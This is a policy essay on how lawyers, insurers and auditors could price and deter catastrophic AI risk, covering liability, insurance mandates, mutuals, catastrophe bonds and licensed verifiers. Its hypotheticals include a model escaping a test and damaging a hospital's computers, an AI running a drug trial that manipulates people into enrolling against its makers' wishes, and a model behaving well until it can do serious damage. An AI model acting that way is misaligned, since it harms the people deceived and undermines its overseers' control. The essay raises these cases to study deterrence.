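Insurers were unevenly prepared for COVID-19. Life insurers had modeled epidemics for years and came through fairly well. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they hadn't expected long lockdowns, and some learned in court that their policies didn't exclude pandemics as they had thought. Cyber insurers were also surprised when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home.

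Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even with little data, but fail badly with one they haven't considered. This fits his cases, though he sorted them after the outcomes were known. Insurers knew about both terrorism and epidemics, but they missed the scale of terrorism and the side effects of epidemics.

The same could happen with AI catastrophe. Any insurer can read about the risk in Anthropic's prospectus, but an underwriter renewing the trucking company's general liability policy may not realize that her policies could cover some of the losses. If insurers had to pay claims on thousands of such policies at once, they would probably react as they did in 2001, and companies could lose their AI cover just when they needed it.

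### Disaster models for cyberattacks and AI

Insurers often estimate rare losses with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible hurricanes or earthquakes and add up the claims. For newer dangers they write scenarios instead. In one, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, an average of three versions weighted by probability. PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023) gives a range from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's rates the mildest version as a 1-in-30-year event and the worst as about 1 in 1,000. Lloyd's members sell insurance, so it has an interest in drawing attention to uninsured losses.

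Insurers would pay for very little of this. The scenario costs the United States over $1 trillion. Trout cites a model by the cyber insurer Coalition in which a 1-in-250-year cyber disaster costs American insurers $30 billion. The two models describe different events, but together they suggest that insurers would cover a few cents of each dollar lost.

Lloyd's (2024) also modeled a pandemic and estimated losses of $13.6 trillion over five years, and up to $41.7 trillion, or 6.4% of world output, in the most severe version. Lost output is a poor measure of a pandemic's harm because it counts a death only through lost work and spending. By this measure, a disease that killed a million retired people might appear less harmful than a long strike at a few large ports.

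AI scenarios are at a much earlier stage. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published its first report on AI losses in January 2026. The association asked 144 people, nearly all underwriters, how plausible and how large various losses would be, according to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*. They expected the greatest impact on professional liability insurance, but also saw risks for cyber, product recall, and accident and health policies. Such a survey is useful for finding silent coverage, but because it is organized by type of policy, it will tend to miss harms that no policy covers.

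Six months later, Trout and colleagues were still urging modeling firms to start building formal AI catastrophe scenarios, with an estimated loss and probability for each. They offer only a rough sketch of their own, in which an AI disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage and costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. They think private insurers could handle losses in the low tens of billions. They regard the worst cases as almost uninsurable without governments. These include a biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure and a model that escapes human control.

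These cases are also hard to model because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, whereas a hurricane model can be checked against a century of storms. The best substitute might be test results on what AI systems can do, but developers know far more about those than insurers do.

### From one injury to extinction

The grades below are judgments about how well each group can notice and prevent a harm, given the contracts and policies companies had in 2026.

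| Harm | Lawyers | Insurers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent's bad advice burns one customer | Good: he can sue their client | Good if the policy covers AI, poor if it excludes AI | Fair: depends on whether the criteria cover the agent's answers |
| One flaw costs each of 10,000 companies $1 million | Fair: most see only their own client's share | Fair: they fear it, but mostly respond with exclusions | Poor: they usually examine one company at a time |
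| A rich developer causes a $1 billion accident | Good: the client would have to pay | Fair: the policy limit covers part of it | Fair: they can find the danger if somebody pays them to test for it |
| A developer causes $1 trillion of harm or mass deaths | Fair: they may know of the danger, but the client can lose only what it has | Poor: nearly all the harm is above the limit | Poor: specialists can find warning signs, but the company decides what to do about them |
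| Slow damage spread over millions of people | Poor: there is seldom a clear defendant | None: there is seldom a claim | Poor: few criteria mention it |
| Human extinction | Poor: they can pass on a scientist's warning, but nobody could sue afterward | None: nobody could make a claim | Poor: the same warning signs, and no penalty for missing them |

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but argue that insuring smaller risks that tend to accompany it could still help. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and damages a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, and the insurer pays, then demands stronger barriers around every test. Those barriers would also make a worse escape less likely.

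Learning from accidents can prevent a catastrophe only if a smaller accident with the same cause comes first. The first sign that a model can design a dangerous virus might be an epidemic. Suppose a trucking company's AI agent gives a customer bad advice about solvents and the customer is burned. The insurer that pays the claim might well insist on a filter to stop the agent from giving advice about solvents, but that filter would not stop a model from designing a virus.

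## What changes would bring catastrophic risk into view?

Lawyers, insurers and auditors mostly overlook AI catastrophes because they would lose little from one and have little access to what developers know. Proposals to change this would raise what they or their clients could lose, or make companies share more information. Nearly all of these changes would need a new law or a bold court ruling.

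### Liability without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat building frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law calls such activities abnormally dangerous and applies strict liability to them. Weil also contributed to Trout and colleagues' report on AI insurance.

He thinks negligence law asks too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else. A developer that ran the usual tests would probably owe no damages if somebody got around its safeguards and used its AI to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

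Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects to applying strict liability to commercial AI in general. In an abstract that Robinette reprints, he points out that many victims already have their own insurance. Suppose the trucking company's customer burns himself and has an $80,000 hospital bill that his health insurance covers. Under strict liability, the trucking company's insurer must cover the same bill, and the company raises its prices to pay the premium. Customers then pay twice for protection against one injury. Geistfeld concludes that they could be worse off even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer.

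This argument is good for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes, which would produce no claims in most years and might overwhelm the victims' own insurers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, likewise find the case for liability strongest for extreme risks and for harm to people who have no contract with the company.

### A charge for near misses

Strict liability still can't make a developer pay more than it has. Weil proposes charging developers for disasters they nearly cause. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Compensation would cover only their injuries. But the system also deceived people against its makers' wishes, and a more capable one might use the same tricks to escape human control. Weil would have the court add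 punitive damages, on top of compensation, for that larger danger.

The hypothetical developer described earlier is worth $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It can ignore $900 billion of that harm because it could never pay for it. Suppose that for every such disaster there are 1,000 smaller escapes, and that in one of them a model breaks out of a test and does $5 million of damage to a hospital's computers.

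| Part of the judgment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the hospital | Its actual loss | $5 million |
| Punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened | $900 billion ÷ 1,000 | $900 million |
| Total | | $905 million |

The developer would have about one such escape a year, so it would pay roughly $900 million a year in punitive damages. Adding the $100 million a year it already expects to lose in a disaster brings the total to $1 billion, the full expected harm. A $200 million safeguard that halved the number of escapes, large and small, would now save the developer about $500 million a year instead of $50 million.

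The result depends on the number of near misses for each disaster, which a court would have to estimate. If there were only five instead of 1,000, the charge would be $180 billion, more than the developer is worth. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage would cause no near misses. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail if near misses were rare, and that lawmakers might then need to consider requiring models to be approved before release, as drugs are by the Food and Drug Administration.

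American courts might also refuse to award so much. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 180 times. The $900 million charge would give the developer a reason to hide the escape. Settling quietly with the hospital would still be expensive, because the hospital's lawyers would know what a court might award, so the greater danger is that the hospital never learns where the attack came from.

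### A broad insurance mandate or a narrow one?

A law could instead require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Weil and Arnold warn that this works only if developers are liable, because an insurer that never has to pay has no reason to charge more for a dangerous model. Trout adds that a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
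| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes, such as weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers, but no captives |
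| What Trout expects | Insurers wait for claims to teach them the price, and the richest developers insure themselves | One specialist insurer studies the danger closely |

Only the broad mandate would require the trucking company to buy cover. Its insurer might ask good questions about solvents, but would have no reason to ask whether the model behind the agent could design a virus.

The narrow mandate's main weakness is that insurers may not offer enough cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, but probably not much more than $500 million. If developers couldn't buy the cover they needed, the mandate would stop them from working, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory" for safety.

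Even $2 billion of cover is small beside the losses from the worst disasters. An insurer with that limit would save only $1 million a year in expected claims by halving a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a trillion-dollar loss. The premium might influence the developer more. If insurers charged the same rates for $2 billion of cover, a developer that cut its rate from 10% to 6% would save $80 million a year. But someone would have to know which safeguards deserved the lower rate. Trout replies that insurers can also refuse cover to a developer that lacks a particular protection, which doesn't require an exact price.

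He also considers the worry that insurers would lobby against any further liability, since they would have to pay for it. He cites a study of the major changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. AI insurers might behave differently, especially if a single company insured every large developer.

### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

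Trout would address the supply problem by encouraging frontier developers to form a mutual. If they refused, regulators would make ordinary insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, and developers could lend it their engineers. It could also enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research, according to *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Dattani wrote with his AIUC colleagues Trout and Kvist.

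Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to be strict with the others, as the owners of nuclear plants are. But a member that expects its own inspection soon may go easy on a rival, and members could write standards that keep newcomers out. A disaster at one developer might also destroy much of the value of the others just when the mutual needed to collect from them.

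A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a liability rule that could push developers toward forming a mutual insurer. If a catastrophe bankrupts the developer responsible, the other developers pay the remaining damages. After a $300 billion disaster at a company worth $100 billion, five rivals might owe $40 billion each, so they would have a strong reason to check beforehand whether the company was neglecting safety. A careful developer could fairly object to paying for a competitor it can't control, so the rule would work better if developers could inspect each other, perhaps through the mutual.

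Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors. An insurer might sell $500 million of bonds and put the money in a trust. Investors earn high interest unless a defined disaster happens. If it does, the trust pays claims and they lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. The interest rate investors demand might also warn the public. If it rose from 8% to 12% after a developer released a new model, everyone could see that investors thought the danger had grown.

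Trout and colleagues are less hopeful about catastrophe bonds, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Somebody would still have to assess the risk before an insurer could sell the bonds. The bonds are also expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### Can the government cover the rest without encouraging risk?

No private insurer, mutual or group of investors could pay for the largest disasters, so several proposals include a government backstop. FDD (2026), a comment to the US Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think tank, lists the usual parts of one in a plan for cyberattacks. The government pays only after the industry's total losses exceed a set threshold. Insurers pay the first part of their losses and a share of the rest, and the law caps the government's total bill. The government later recovers some of what it paid.

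A backstop can create its own moral hazard. Suppose the government caps the $100 billion developer's liability at $50 billion and pays for everything above that. The developer's expected loss from the trillion-dollar disaster falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so it has less reason to prevent one. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism backstop created moral hazard. The government recovers money it pays out under that program through surcharges on later premiums, but this doesn't restore the incentive, because careful and careless companies alike pay the surcharges.

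The government could charge for its promise in advance. Trout (2024) proposes compulsory disaster insurance, with a fee for each large training run based on how much computing it uses. The fee would help pay for safety research. In the example, a fair price for the government's $950 billion share would be $950 million a year, more than enough to influence the developer's decisions. But a fee based on computing encourages developers to train fewer large models without encouraging them to make those models safer. A fee based on danger would require the government to estimate the danger, and its estimate for nuclear reactors was badly wrong.

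A government that promises to pay can ask for something in return, such as better security or more openness. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks. Private insurers couldn't run these tests themselves.

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also proposes a backstop, which the government would introduce in stages. He also wants a federal database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a working group of state insurance regulators, and licensed private verifiers. His main aim is to speed up the use of AI by making it easier to insure. The database and the verifiers could also help with catastrophic risk, but a backstop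 that mainly reassured companies like the trucking firm could increase the use of AI without making the models any safer.

### Reports of accidents and near accidents

Insurers and courts could do little with these new powers if they never heard about near misses. SB 53 generally doesn't require developers to report a loss of control that hurts nobody, which is the kind of event Weil wants to charge for. A better rule would base reporting on what the model did, so that a developer would have to report a model reaching a computer outside its test even if nobody got hurt.

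Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, a database that insurers share, and an anonymous channel for voluntary reports like the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Insurers have little reason to start such a database alone, since competitors would benefit from their data. The database would also have no claims from types of disaster that have never happened.

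### Scenarios that insurers must answer

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes filling that gap by copying an exercise from terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact coordinates and estimate the losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much of the total they and the government would each pay.

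All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4–7 million a year. An AI version might describe an AI model helping somebody release a virus, or a flaw that makes thousands of companies' AI agents send money to criminals on the same day. The underwriter who renews the trucking company's policy would then have to check whether it would pay.

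Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which a single scenario would capture poorly. But they argue that a virus or a power failure does similar damage whatever causes it, so insurers can reuse much of what they learn. They also argue that such exercises needn't spread panic, because putting a figure on each loss makes people take the least plausible stories less seriously. However, the exercise estimates the cost of a disaster, not its likelihood. It could make insurers notice a danger they had never considered, but it wouldn't give them enough information to set a price for covering it.

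### Less secrecy for safety findings

Test results are the best evidence of how likely a disaster is, and developers' lawyers have reasons to keep them private. Lawmakers could deny legal privilege to any test of whether a model can help with a weapon or escape control, no matter who ordered it. Victims and insurers would then be more likely to see the results, but developers might run fewer tests or write vaguer reports.

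They could instead protect the reports while making companies share them. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for investigations after a cyberattack. Trout and colleagues want governments to change the rules on court evidence so that companies have less reason to bury or destroy data about incidents. If a developer could give a frank report to a regulator and its insurer without handing it to everyone who might sue, it would have less reason to keep the report bland.

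This protection would make it harder for victims to prove their claims. A hospital seeking punitive damages under Weil's plan would need to show how dangerous the escape was, and the frankest account of that would be in the protected report. A reasonable compromise might protect the engineers' opinions and recommendations but let victims see the logs and test scores. Lawmakers would also have to require the tests, or a developer could avoid creating damaging evidence by not running them.

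### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues for licensing auditors in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, and private "independent verification organizations" would test whether models meet that standard. She compares this to a crash test. Accreditation alone might show only that an auditor is competent to check a company against its own promises. Hadfield developed the idea with colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it.

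Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their securities. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's work, and with that expertise it would have less need for private verifiers.

Supporters of licensing cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory in its early decades because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers can pay for testing today because customers want products that won't hurt them. But a frontier model may hurt people who never bought it, so he would rather have developers' insurers do the verifying.

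But Weil concedes that, for the most extreme disasters, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Legislators could apply the same rule to auditors. But an audit firm worth $50 million could lose no more than that, so the threat to auditors' careers would deter carelessness more than the damages would. A more direct way to fix the problem of who pays verifiers would be for lawmakers to have the licensing agency assign each one and pay it from a levy on developers. In the Gujarat experiment, a similar change made auditors far more honest.

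### What has happened to the bills?

Legislators have taken up licensed verifiers more readily than compulsory insurance.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Requires audits of frontier developers and continuing checks of the largest ones by licensed verifiers | Introduced in July 2026; still in committee in September |
| SB 813, California | Would have shielded developers from injury lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed |
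| Connecticut's AI law | Starts a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates help companies in court without fully protecting them | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Virginia study | Directs a state commission to examine the idea | Ordered |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the yearly audits would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and verifiers would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. The bill doesn't connect these audits to insurance, though Weil thinks an amendment could.

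SB 813 followed an idea from the policy analyst Dean Ball. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains, developers who volunteered for private certification would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. This gives developers a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to go beyond it. Weil and Arnold oppose such shields while nobody knows which precautions work. A shield could also undo most of the other proposals, because insurers have no reason to look for dangers that can't lead to a claim.

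### A substitute for a public regulator, or the start of one?

Skeptics argue that all of this is a roundabout way to avoid creating a public regulator. An agency with its own scientists could order a developer to stop before anyone got hurt, without waiting for a lawsuit or worrying about losing a client. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary White House Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. American nuclear insurers, the most encouraging example for supporters of private governance, always worked alongside a powerful regulator.

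Private governance could also make a regulator harder to set up. Licensed verifiers would hire many of the few people who can test frontier models, perhaps at salaries the government can't match, and legislators might consider the problem solved. Trout calls this worry "very warranted", but answers that private rules often work better when companies fear government intervention, and that governments sometimes adopt measures insurers tried first, as with airbags.

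Hadfield argues that a government tester would have no reliable tests to run yet, because researchers still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. She expects a market for verification to attract the money and talent to solve this problem. That is plausible, but a government could also pay for the research directly. Weil and Arnold describe transparency and outside evaluation as preparation for further action, and compare them to climate science, which was clear for decades without making fossil fuel companies change course.

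Whether private verifiers prepare the way for a regulator depends largely on who keeps the results. In the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have reported at least twice a year to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An agency that received those reports would gradually learn which tests predict trouble and which verifiers are lenient. According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill would override new state duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. If Congress passed it but gave the federal agency too few staff to read the reports, states could not require their own audits.
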